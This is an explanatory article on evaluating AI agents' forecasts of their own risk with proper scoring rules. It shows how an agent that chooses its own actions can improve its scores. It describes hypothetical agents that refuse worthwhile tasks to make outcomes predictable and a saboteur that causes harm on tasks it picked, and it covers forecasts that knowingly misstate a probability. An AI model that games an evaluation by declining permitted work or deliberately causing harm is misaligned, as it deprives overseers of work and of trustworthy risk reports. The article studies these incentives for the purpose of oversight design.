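# Scoring an agent's predictions of its own risk when the agent also chooses the action

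## How probability forecasts are scored, and the assumption that fails when the forecaster acts

An AI agent is a system, now usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages, and spending money. Before an action, an overseer can ask the agent how likely it is to end in a defined harm or failure, such as a deleted database or a payment to the wrong account. The probability the agent gives is its risk forecast. If these forecasts were trustworthy, the overseer could let low-risk actions through and hold the rest for a person to check.

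That kind of trust has to rest on a record, which the overseer can build by scoring the agent's forecasts against what happened over many actions. Meteorologists and statisticians have been developing ways to score forecasts since 1950, mostly for weather forecasters, who can't affect whether it rains. But an agent chooses the action whose outcome it forecasts, and it often has a dull, safe action available whose outcome is easy to predict. The usual scores assume that the forecaster can't affect the outcome, and the algebra behind them shows exactly where that assumption enters.

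### The Brier and logarithmic scores

Let p be the stated probability of harm, and let y be 1 if harm follows and 0 if it does not. The Brier score is the squared difference (p − y)². The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, which is −ln p if harm follows and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. An evaluator averages either score over many forecasts, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.81 and a logarithmic score of 2.30 if harm follows, and scores of 0.01 and about 0.11 if it does not. The Brier score of a single forecast never exceeds 1, but the logarithmic score is infinite if an agent states 0 and then causes harm.

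Glenn Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, had a practical worry. Forecasters often find it easier to work out how a forecast will affect their score than to analyse the weather, and so, as Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, put it, they end up "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier wanted a score that gave them no reason to. Suppose the forecaster believes that the probability of harm is q but states p. The expected Brier score is

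q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term on the right contains p, and it is zero when p = q and positive everywhere else. So the forecaster does best by stating q. The logarithmic score has the same property, which its slope makes plain:

d/dp [−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p)] = (p − q) / (p(1 − p)).

The slope is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it, so the expected score is again lowest at p = q, the honest forecast. A score is strictly proper if its expected value is lowest only when the forecast equals the believed probability. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit the logarithmic score to I. J. Good in 1952 and the first clear statement of propriety to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

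Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Under absolute error, |p − y|, a forecaster who believes the probability is 0.3 expects an error of 0.42 if they state 0.3, but only 0.30 if they state 0. In general, a forecaster minimizes expected absolute error by rounding every belief to 0 or 1.

Even when the forecaster cannot affect the outcome, as with weather, strict propriety guarantees only that an honest forecast has a better expected score, by the forecaster's own beliefs, than any other forecast that person could give. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that when two forecasters are both somewhat wrong, different proper scores can rank them differently, even with unlimited data.

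The remaining term in the Brier algebra, q(1 − q), matters more here. It is an honest forecaster's expected score, which is 0.25 when the probability of harm is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.1, and about 0.01 when it is 0.01. For a weather forecaster, this term simply reflects how hard the day's weather is to predict.

### Calibration, resolution and skill

A forecaster is calibrated if harm follows 10% of its forecasts of 0.1, 50% of its forecasts of 0.5, and so on. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency of harm is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which cases will go wrong.

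An example in Brier's paper covers ten occasions, on three of which it rained. The base rate, the share of cases in which the event happened, is therefore 0.3. A forecaster who announced a 30% chance of rain every time would have matched that rate exactly, but nobody could have used those forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into parts that separate the two virtues. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, sets it out as follows. Group the N cases by the forecast they received. Let n_k be the number of cases with forecast p_k, let f_k be the share of those cases in which the event happened, and let f be the base rate over all cases. Then

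Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty, where

- reliability = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − p_k)²
- resolution = Σ (n_k/N)(f_k − f)²
- uncertainty = f(1 − f).

Despite its name, the reliability term measures miscalibration, so a lower value is better. Resolution measures how much the event's frequency differs between cases that received different forecasts. Uncertainty depends only on the outcomes.

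Siegert also found a much shorter derivation than Murphy's, which compares the scores of three sets of forecasts. The first set is the forecasts as issued. The second replaces each forecast with the frequency observed in its group, and its improvement over the first is the reliability term. The third replaces every forecast with the base rate. Its score is the uncertainty term, and the second set's improvement over it is the resolution term.

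The same pieces give the skill score, which compares a forecaster with some simple baseline. In the general form that Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give, it is the forecaster's improvement over the baseline divided by the improvement that a perfect forecast would make. A perfect forecast has a Brier score of 0, so the formula reduces to

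skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score) / (baseline's Brier score).

A skill score of 1 means the forecasts were perfect, 0 means they were no better than the baseline, and a negative score means they were worse than the baseline. When the baseline is the constant base-rate forecast, skill equals resolution minus reliability, all divided by uncertainty.

Here are three forecasters for the same ten occasions. Two give constant forecasts that Brier considered. The third, who is invented, says 0.6 on five occasions, including all the rainy ones, and 0 on the other five.

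| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Skill against base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Always 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.22 | −0.05 |
| 0.6 or 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.43 |

(Brier's own figures for the constants are 0.42 and 0.44, because the 1950 formula adds up the squared errors for both "rain" and "no rain" and so comes out twice as large. The ten real forecasts in the paper scored 0.19 on that scale, or 0.095 on this one, a skill of 0.55.)

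The forecaster who always says 0.3 and the one who says 0.6 or 0 are equally well calibrated and differ only in resolution. An evaluator can correct the forecaster who always says 0.2 by reading every 0.2 as 0.3. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can always enforce reliability (calibration) but cannot improve resolution.

Gneiting and Raftery give two warnings about skill scores. The first is that a skill score is generally not proper even when the score it is built on is, although Murphy showed that for the Brier skill score the gain from misreporting becomes negligible as independent forecasts accumulate. The second is that two forecasters' scores are directly comparable only over exactly the same set of situations, because some places and seasons are easier to forecast than others. Meteorologists use skill scores to try to correct for this. But two agents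 given identical tasks can take different actions and so forecast quite different things, and the base rate used as the baseline then depends on what each agent did.

Evaluations of language models often report two other measures. Expected calibration error sorts forecasts into bins, takes the absolute difference between the average forecast and the observed frequency of harm in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by its number of cases. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen case that ended in harm received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen case that did not, with ties counting as half.

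Calibration error and AUROC each leave out something that the Brier score includes. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, prove that a forecaster can discard all the distinctions within each bin and still have a calibration error of zero. AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so it ignores whether the probabilities are accurate. In their experiment, the model Gemma 4 31B worked through 201 tasks from Tau2-Bench, a test of conversational agents, and stated its chance of success at each step. Its answers clustered around 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00. Recalibrating them changed AUROC by just 0.01, but it improved the logarithmic score, averaged over the steps of each task, by 5.67. That moved the model from far worse than a constant base-rate forecast to about level with one.

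### McCarthy's assumption and how it fails

The algebra above varies p while holding q fixed. McCarthy's 1956 paper made this condition explicit in its fourth assumption, that neither the forecaster nor the client who pays for the forecast "can influence the predicted event". *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes this assumption and adds that most later work on scoring rules assumes that the forecast does not affect the event.

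Recent work on AI agents relies on a different form of this condition. Raghu and colleagues prove that their score for whole sequences of an agent's forecasts is strictly proper, but the proof assumes that the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, is fixed. This assumption is reasonable when evaluating a finished agent, but not when developers train the agent on the score, because training can change its actions as well as its forecasts.

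Publishing a forecast can by itself break McCarthy's assumption. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers consult the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money. In their example, announcing a probability of 0.3 produces an actual probability of about 0.25. Only 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are self-consistent, meaning that the announced probability equals the one it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper score there are cases with exactly one self-consistent forecast in which some other forecast has a better expected score. Sometimes no correct forecast exists. In a stylised Covid example from Boeken and colleagues, policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability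 of many cases exceeds one half, and distancing always works. A forecast above one half then guarantees few cases and any other forecast guarantees many, so every possible forecast is wrong.

A forecaster who advises someone else can also influence the event by steering that person's choice. The client may ask what would happen under each option and then pick one. In the setting studied in Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules*, the client asks for a recommendation and a forecast of its outcome, then follows the recommendation. Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* identifies a conflict of interest, because an adviser scored on accuracy gains by manipulating the client towards the more predictable option. The client may then choose a mediocre project over a promising but uncertain one because the adviser knows how the mediocre one will turn out.

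A forecaster may also be able to influence the outcome by acting. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) give the example of a company that runs an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on whether a product will be released successfully. An employee who works on the product can bet on failure and then cause it, so the market may encourage sabotage. They raise the same concern about markets on terrorist attacks.

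If the newspaper sealed its forecast until after the event, depositors could not react to it, and the ordinary theory would apply again. The same is true of an adviser whose client decides before reading the forecast, although the client then gets no use from the advice. Sealing the forecast does not help with the saboteur on the product team or with an AI agent. The agent still sets p by what it states and q by what it does, so it has a reason to prefer actions with predictable results. An adviser whose client always follows the recommendations is in a similar position, so theorems about advisers are relevant to agents.

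McCarthy (1981) came near the problem in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. He recalled the 1956 paper as being about how to pay a weatherman so that he reports his real probabilities, and then turned to a contractor whose own actions determine how a business turns out. McCarthy conjectured that only selling the contractor the business, so that he bears the results himself, would fully motivate him. He offered no proof and called the ideas in the letter "all programmatic".

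### Five agents and 1,000 tasks

We can compare the measures with a small example in which an agent receives 1,000 tasks. Attempting a task causes harm with probability 0.1 in the low-hazard half and 0.5 in the high-hazard half. On any task, the agent may instead take a safe action, such as declining or handing the task to a person, which causes harm with probability 0.01. A completed attempt is worth 1, the safe action is worth 0, and each harm subtracts 4. The arithmetic uses expected frequencies to exclude luck, so 500 attempts at a hazard of 0.1 count as exactly 50 harms.

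With these values, the expected harm of attempting a high-hazard task outweighs the benefit, so declining it is prudent avoidance. Declining a low-hazard task, which we call retreat, gives up work that is worthwhile on average in exchange for an outcome that is easy to forecast.

| Agent | What it does | Its risk forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Informed attempter | Attempts all 1,000 tasks | 0.1 on low-hazard tasks, 0.5 on high-hazard tasks |
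| Uninformed attempter | Attempts all 1,000 tasks | 0.3 every time |
| Selective agent | Attempts the low-hazard half, takes the safe action on the rest | 0.1 for attempts, 0.01 for safe actions |
| Refuser | Takes the safe action on all 1,000 tasks | 0.01 every time |
| Saboteur | Causes harm on 500 tasks of its choosing and none on the rest | 1 on the tasks it has picked, 0 on the others |

The two attempters behave identically and differ only in what they know. If an agent cannot tell the halves apart, its best forecast is 0.3, the average of the two hazards. The saboteur is an extreme case of the employee from the prediction market, since it predicts where harm will occur and then makes sure that it does. All five agents state the probabilities they believe, so dishonesty explains none of the differences between them.

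## Why an honest score still pays an agent to choose predictable actions

If an agent states the true harm probability p of its chosen action, its expected Brier score is p(1 − p), as with any honest forecast. Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't change the chance of rain, the agent sets p when it chooses the action. Since p(1 − p) peaks at 0.5 and falls to zero at both ends, the agent can improve its expected score without misstating p by switching to an action whose harm probability is further from 0.5.

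With the logarithmic score, the honest agent's expected loss is −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is the entropy of the outcome, a standard measure of uncertainty, and it has the same general shape.

| Probability of harm | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.325 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.056 |

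An action that causes harm 99% of the time scores as well as one that causes harm 1% of the time, because the score doesn't account for harm being bad. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a starker example, in which an adviser's client follows every recommendation. The client's best option leads to any of m outcomes with equal probability, while another option is certain to lead to a bad outcome. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better, an honest adviser expects to score 1/m for recommending the best option and 1 for recommending the bad one.

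### Why a different proper score does not help

Every strictly proper score has this side effect. For any fixed report, the expected loss is p times the loss if harm follows plus 1 − p times the loss if it does not, which is a straight line when plotted against the true probability p. At each p, the honest report has the lowest line. The honest agent's expected loss therefore follows the lower edge of all these lines, which can only bend downwards, like a dome. Strict propriety means that no report is best at two different probabilities, so the dome has no straight stretch. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, draws the same picture upside down, with payments in place of losses.

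Under a strictly proper score, an honest agent's expected penalty is a dome-shaped function of the probability of harm, so at most two probabilities can give the same expected penalty. If the agent can choose among three actions with different harm probabilities, the score must therefore favour some of them over others. The evaluator can adjust the score to change which actions it favours, but can't make it neutral among all three.

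Flattening the expected-loss curve would also remove the reward for knowing which tasks are dangerous. The uninformed attempter, which predicts 0.3 on every task, has an expected Brier loss of 0.21. The informed attempter has an expected loss of 0.09 on half the tasks and 0.25 on the other half, which averages 0.17. Its advantage of 0.04 exists only because the curve bends. The same curvature also rewards an agent for avoiding uncertain tasks. In this example, avoidance improves the score far more than knowledge does, since taking the safe action every time cuts the expected loss to 0.0099.

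### The weight at which retreat begins

An agent usually has some reason to do the work as well as to forecast it. Suppose it maximises

expected value of the task − w × expected forecast loss,

where w is the weight on forecasting. Developers set a weight of this kind whenever they train a model on a reward that combines correct results with accurate confidence. Let D be the amount by which attempting a task beats the safe action in expected value. If D is positive and the attempt is harder to forecast, the agent gives up the attempt when

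w > D / (loss from attempting − loss from the safe action).

In the running example, a low-hazard attempt is worth 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 and the safe action is worth −4 × 0.01 = −0.04, so D is 0.64. The Brier losses are 0.09 for the attempt and 0.0099 for the safe action, a difference of 0.0801. The agent therefore switches to the safe action when w exceeds 0.64/0.0801, or about 8. With logarithmic losses of 0.3251 and 0.0560, the threshold is about 2.4.

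Most of the gap between the two thresholds exists because logarithmic losses are on a larger scale. Rescaling the logarithmic score so that both curves peak at 0.25 raises its threshold to about 6.6. The threshold stays below 8 because entropy rises more steeply than the other curve just above zero.

With w = 8, one unit of Brier loss counts as much as eight completed tasks, so only a heavy emphasis on forecasting would make the agent abandon these particular tasks. Tasks with thinner margins go sooner. Without any forecast score, the agent should attempt every task with a hazard below 0.26, the point at which 1 − 4p equals −0.04. The Brier score lowers that cutoff:

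| Weight on the Brier score | Agent attempts tasks with hazard below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.05 |

Declining a task with a hazard above 0.26 is prudent avoidance at any weight. Declining a task with a hazard between the cutoff and 0.26 is retreat, and some retreat occurs even at a weight of 1.

The same formula covers sabotage. Suppose wrecking a task on purpose always causes harm and completes nothing, so it is worth −4. Compared with the safe action, sabotage gives up 3.96 in value to reduce Brier loss by 0.0099, so it is the better choice only if w exceeds 400. If the agent has no safe action and the alternative is a high-hazard attempt, worth −1 with an expected Brier loss of 0.25, sabotage becomes the better choice once w exceeds 12. Refusing usually gives up much less value than sabotage to make the outcome predictable, so refusal is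 the more likely problem when an agent is free to decline.

### Workers who predict their own actions

Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, analyse a closely related trade-off in crowdsourcing. A requester pays workers to photograph a particular place and wants to know in advance when each will turn up. Each worker declares a probability for each possible action, such as 90% daytime and 10% night. The next day, the worker sees the weather and chooses an action. The worker receives whatever that action is worth to them in that weather, plus a reward that depends on the declaration and the action.

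In their example, the worker expects sun with probability 0.7, cloud with 0.2 and rain with 0.1. Daytime work is worth 10 in sun, 5 under cloud and 0 in rain, and night work is worth 0, 5 and 8. A natural plan is to work in the daytime if it is sunny, work at night if it rains, and toss a coin if it is cloudy. This plan gives a 0.8 chance of daytime work and is worth 8.8 on average before any reward.

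The reward is the spherical score, which is strictly proper. It equals α times the declared probability of the chosen action, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared declared probabilities. If α = 5 and the worker declares a probability of 0.8 for going in the daytime and 0.2 for going at night, the worker earns 4.85 for going in the daytime and 1.21 for going at night.

On a cloudy day, the work is worth 5 either way, but the reward is 3.64 higher for working in the daytime, so the worker has no reason to toss the coin. The true chance of daytime work is then 0.9, so the declaration of 0.8 was wrong even though it matched the plan. A worker who drops the coin toss from the start and declares 0.9 raises the total from 12.92 to 13.33. The work is still worth 8.8, so the whole gain comes from being more predictable.

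Oka and colleagues call a declaration self-fulfilling if it matches a plan that the worker will still want to follow once the weather is known. They prove that the worker's best declaration is self-fulfilling for every possible worker exactly when the reward is a strictly proper score. (They assume that the worker can find the best declaration and has the weather probabilities right.)

One half of the proof shows that the best declaration must match the plan behind it. If it didn't, the worker could keep the plan, declare the plan's true probabilities and expect a higher reward under a strictly proper score. Similarly, if the worker would want to depart from the plan in some weather, a plan that already included that change would have been worth more.

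For the other half, suppose the score is not strictly proper. Then for some true distribution, a false declaration scores at least as well as the true one. Oka and colleagues construct a worker whose weather probabilities equal that distribution, and who has a different, hugely valuable action for each kind of weather. No reward will change what this worker does, so their actions follow the true distribution even though the best declaration is false.

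Strict propriety therefore makes self-forecasts accurate, but partly by changing behaviour, and the change can make the agent do worse at its task. When α is 10, the worker does best by declaring daytime for certain and going in the daytime whatever the weather. This earns 18 in total, compared with about 17.86 for going at night when it rains. The forecast is honest and exactly right because the worker has stopped responding to the rain. The worker loses 8 on a rainy day as a result, or 0.8 on average across all weathers. The worker switches to this plan when α reaches about 8.5.

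Oka and colleagues show that this loss cannot exceed the maximum reward, α, because a worker abandons the most valuable plan only if the extra reward makes up for the lost value. The same argument applies to an AI agent. An honest forecast has an expected Brier loss between 0 and 0.25, so the agent gives up at most 0.25w of expected value per task, or 0.693w with the logarithmic score. Keeping w small is the simplest protection against retreat to predictable actions, but it also weakens the agent's reason to forecast carefully.

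Oka and colleagues prove that, as in the coin toss example, a worker never needs to randomise, because the expected reward favours declarations that concentrate on fewer actions. Finding the best plan can still mean checking an enormous number of combinations, so they propose a shortcut. The worker starts with any declaration, finds the best action for each kind of weather, declares the resulting probabilities, and repeats until nothing changes. In simulations with four to eight actions, the shortcut took about two rounds on average and always reached more than 92% of the best attainable total.

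Another of their simulations more closely resembles retreat. Simulated workers with eight possible actions considered four scenarios, declared which actions they might take, and then met a scenario they had not considered. The larger the reward, the fewer actions they declared possible, and the more often they kept to one of those even when another action was worth more to them. This suits a requester, who can plan around people with narrow habits. The overseer of an AI agent also wants accurate forecasts, but not if the agent stops adapting to what it finds.

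### Scores that never pay for harm

The worker chooses a plan and a declaration together. A forecaster may also be able to act after its forecast is fixed, and the score then gives it an incentive to influence the outcome. After stating a 0.1 probability of harm, an agent has a Brier loss of 0.81 if harm follows and 0.01 if it does not, so it has an incentive to prevent harm. After stating 0.9, the losses are reversed and the agent has an incentive to cause harm.

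Treutlein, Hudson and colleagues, in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, explain the agent's stake in the outcome by comparing forecasting with trading. Maximising a proper score is equivalent to buying securities that pay out if an event happens, until their price reaches what the trader thinks they are worth. A trader who has bought many of them wants the event to happen.

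Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, look for proper scores without this danger. In their setting, a principal (a person or company) pays for the forecasts and prefers some outcomes to others. The forecasters can act to change the outcome after reporting and, unlike the photographers, care only about the payment. Shi and colleagues call a score principal-aligned if it never rewards an action that leaves the principal worse off, and they characterise all proper scores with this property.

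With two outcomes, we can find such a score by tilting the dome. Add a fine of c for every harm to the Brier loss. The fine does not depend on the forecast, so honesty remains the best policy, and the honest agent's expected loss becomes

p(1 − p) + cp.

The slope of this expression is 1 + c − 2p. If the fine c is at least 1, the slope is positive for every p below 1, so the agent can never lower its expected loss by making harm more likely. The same fine removes the incentive to cause harm after a forecast of 0.9, because the loss is then at least 1.01 if the agent causes harm and 0.81 if it avoids it. Treutlein and colleagues use the case c = 1, written as an equivalent payment, to show that a strictly proper score can always favour one chosen outcome.

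But the fine makes retreat more attractive. With c = 1, the expected loss is 0.19 for a low-hazard attempt and 0.0199 for the safe action. The fine raises the difference from 0.0801 to 0.1701, so the agent starts to retreat at a weight of about 3.8 instead of 8. The fine protects a principal who cares only about harm. An overseer also wants the work done, but the outcome the agent forecasts doesn't include whether the work gets done.

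If the forecast outcome covered everything the principal values, alignment would also rule out retreat. The honest agent's payment would then have to depend only on the principal's expected value, and never fall as that value rises. If two sets of probabilities with the same expected value earned different payments, the agent could gain by choosing an action that was very slightly worse for the principal. In the running example, the agent would forecast the value of its action, counting 1 for a completed attempt and subtracting 4 for a harm, and would be paid more when it honestly expects a higher value. The low-hazard attempt then beats the safe action at any weight.

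Such a scheme has two drawbacks. The overseer must value every result, which is harder than recording whether a defined harm occurred. When there are more than two outcomes, the scheme can strictly reward an honest forecast of the expected value but not of each outcome's probability. Oesterheld and Conitzer find the same limit for advisers. In the running example, the overseer can still calculate an attempt's harm probability from its stated value, but could not if there were several kinds of harm. Other remedies require the agent to forecast the outcomes of actions it does not take.

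Alignment also becomes expensive when many forecasters can affect the same event. Shi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the cost to the principal of an aligned mechanism, relative to one that ignores alignment, grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, give the intuition. In an ordinary market based on scoring rules, forecasters report in turn. Each receives the score of their own forecast and pays the score of the one before, so most of the payments cancel out. Under alignment, each forecaster needs a separate stake in the good outcome, larger than anything they could gain in the market by causing a bad one. This problem does not arise with a single agent, but it would with a large group of agents forecasting a shared system.

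A principal can always save money by paying almost nothing, so comparing the mechanisms' costs means little unless we fix how strongly each one rewards honesty. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) correct their definition of that strength in an erratum. Under the corrected definition, a score provides incentive c if, for every constant "dummy" report, honesty has an expected score at least c higher than the dummy's under some true distribution. The Brier score provides an incentive of 0.25, because the hardest dummy to beat is 0.5, and honesty scores 0.25 more than it when the outcome is certain.

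### When only the forecast moves the outcome

In the bank-run example, the forecaster affects the outcome only through its forecast. If announcing p makes the event happen with probability f(p), Oesterheld and colleagues call p a fixed point when f(p) = p. The expected Brier loss at a fixed point is again p(1 − p), so the bank run's fixed points of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 have expected losses of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. A newspaper's AI that chose among these three to maximise its score would avoid 0.6 and be indifferent between a forecast that leaves the bank probably safe and one that makes it likely to fail. Treutlein and colleagues prove that every symmetric strictly proper score gives the best expected score to the fixed points furthest from one half.

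The best announcement often isn't a fixed point. Suppose the only fixed point is 0.3, and the announcement p only weakly affects the event's probability, so that f(p) = 0.225 + 0.25p. The expected Brier loss is 0.225 − 0.2p + 0.5p². The accurate announcement of 0.3 has a loss of 0.21, but announcing 0.2 gives the minimum loss, 0.205. The event then happens with probability 0.275, so the forecaster knowingly understates it by 0.075.

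The slope of the expected Brier loss explains why this is the normal case. At a fixed point, the slope is (1 − 2p)f′(p), where f′(p) is the strength of the forecast's influence. An accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1 can therefore be optimal only if p is exactly one half or the forecast has no influence at that point. Otherwise, a small misstatement in the right direction makes the outcome slightly easier to predict and barely reduces accuracy, because squared error grows slowly at first. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being a fixed point.

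The size of the error depends on the score. If changing the forecast shifts the true probability by at most L times as much, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is wrong by at most L/2. For the logarithmic score, the bound is about 0.22L. For two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues find scores that make the error arbitrarily small, but they prove that any score with such a tight guarantee needs very uneven stakes. An expert might stand to gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents when it is near one half.

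With three or more outcomes, even that option is no longer available. However the evaluator designs the score, there are worlds where the error grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence when that influence is small. Roughly, this is because a score that rises very steeply in one direction is comparatively flat across it, and a forecaster can misreport along the flat direction without losing much score. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes and a Brier-type score. The straight-line distance between the optimal forecast's probabilities and the true ones averaged 0.10. The response to the forecast is always linear in these toy worlds, so the figure is weak evidence about real forecasters.

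They also describe training procedures that avoid the problem without changing the score. These procedures hold the outcome distribution fixed while improving the forecast, let the world respond to the new forecast, and then repeat. Under suitable conditions this leads to a fixed point, because the forecaster is never rewarded for changing the outcome. By analogy, developers of an acting agent could use the forecast score to adjust only the agent's stated predictions, and let the value of the work determine which action it chooses.

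An agent may face both kinds of distortion. If an overseer blocks every action whose stated risk exceeds a limit, both the forecast and the agent's choice of action affect whether harm occurs. If the overseer only records the forecast, only the choice of action affects whether harm occurs, and the agent's best forecast is the honest one.

This makes retreat harder to detect than misreporting. If a forecaster announces 0.2 when the true probability is 0.275, counting outcomes reveals the mismatch. With a Brier weight above 8, our agent would take the safe action on all 1,000 tasks, state 0.01 each time and cause 10 harms. Its forecasts would be honest and perfectly calibrated, but it would give up worthwhile work with an expected value of 320 on the low-hazard half of the tasks.

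## What calibration, resolution and ranking measures show for five example agents

The choice of measure determines whether an evaluator notices an agent that always takes the safe action. All five agents in the running example state the true harm probability of the action they choose, so the reliability term is zero for each and the Brier score is uncertainty minus resolution. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) proves that resolution is the variance of the forecasts after recalibration. These agents need no recalibration, so their resolution is the variance of the probabilities they state.

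The informed attempter causes 50 harms on the low-hazard half and 250 on the high-hazard half, a base rate of 0.3. Its scores are

- Brier score = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.17
- uncertainty = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21
- resolution = 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.3)² = 0.04.

AUROC compares each of the 300 harmful tasks with each of the 700 harmless ones, which makes 210,000 pairs. In 250 × 450 = 112,500 of them, the harmful task had the higher forecast. Another 50 × 450 + 250 × 250 = 85,000 pairs are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (112,500 + 42,500)/210,000, or about 0.74.

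The selective agent causes 50 harms on its 500 attempts and 5 on its 500 safe actions, a base rate of 0.055. Its scores are

- Brier score = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.050
- uncertainty = 0.055 × 0.945 = 0.052
- resolution = 0.5 × (0.1 − 0.055)² + 0.5 × (0.01 − 0.055)² = 0.002.

It has 55 × 945 = 51,975 pairs, of which 24,750 are in the right order and 24,975 are ties, so its AUROC is about 0.72.

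The table also divides resolution by uncertainty, which gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts account for.

| Agent | Harms | Calibration error | Brier score | Uncertainty | Resolution | Resolution ÷ uncertainty | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed attempter | 300 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Uninformed attempter | 300 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
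| Selective agent | 55 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.72 |
| Refuser | 10 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Saboteur | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

### Calibration error and the raw Brier score

Calibration error is the same for an agent that does useful work, one that does nothing and one that wrecks half its tasks, but it still helps whoever acts on the forecasts. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) imagine someone who loses 0.1 by carrying an umbrella on a dry day and 0.9 by getting caught in the rain without one. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, that person should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is at least 0.1. If the forecasts are only calibrated, this is still the best rule based on the forecasts alone. An overseer can likewise act on the refuser's forecast of 0.01 as if it were the true probability.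 Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, gives a similar guarantee for an agent that acts on calibrated predictions, but assumes that the agent cannot change its environment. Neither guarantee covers how an agent chooses what to make predictable.

The raw Brier score distinguishes the five agents, but it ranks the saboteur first and the refuser second. The refuser's score is about 17 times better than the informed attempter's, but none of this advantage comes from its forecasts, which have no resolution. Its score is low because its uncertainty term is 0.0099, compared with 0.21 for the informed attempter.

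Psychologists have the same difficulty when they ask people how confident they are in their own answers. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, point out that the outcome being predicted is the person's own performance. The Brier score's uncertainty term is largest when people are right about half the time and shrinks as their accuracy approaches 100%, so practice can improve the score without improving self-knowledge. AUROC also changes with task performance.

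One remedy is to adjust the difficulty until everyone succeeds equally often. Another, which Fleming and Lau favour, measures how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, then compares this with the best separation that person's performance would allow. Neither can easily be applied to the refuser, because it undoes any adjustment of difficulty by declining the task and makes no attempts from which to measure its performance.

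### What zero resolution can and cannot reveal

The refuser's resolution of zero is useful because it shows that its good Brier score does not come from distinguishing one case from another. But the uninformed attempter, which tries everything and causes 300 harms, has the same resolution and the same AUROC of 0.5 as the refuser, which tries nothing and causes 10. An evaluator who sees only these two measures cannot tell the agents apart.

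People also forecast this way. *Metacognition about the past and future* notes that when conditions are stable, a good strategy for people predicting their own success is to work out their average success rate and state it on every trial. Like the uninformed attempter, someone who does this is well calibrated and has no resolution, but they aren't avoiding anything.

Low resolution doesn't prove ignorance either, because an agent can lower its resolution by acting well on what it knows. The selective agent knows what the informed attempter knows, and uses it to decline the tasks that are not worth attempting. Its resolution is one twentieth as large because declining the high-hazard half of the tasks replaced forecasts of 0.5 with forecasts of 0.01, which are much closer to its other forecasts of 0.1.

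The selective agent compares more favorably on AUROC, at 0.72 against 0.74, but only because it correctly predicts more risk when it attempts a task than when it declines one. It predicts 0.1 for every attempt, so it does not rank its attempts by risk at all.

An agent can earn that credit even if it can't tell the two halves apart. Suppose it tosses a coin for each task, attempts the task on heads and takes the safe action on tails. It forecasts 0.3 for attempts and 0.01 for safe actions, and both forecasts match the actual rates. Its AUROC is 0.78, which is higher than the informed attempter's, and its resolution is 0.021, ten times the selective agent's. An evaluator can remove this credit by scoring attempts separately from safe actions, but this reduces the selective agent's resolution to zero as well as the coin-tosser's.

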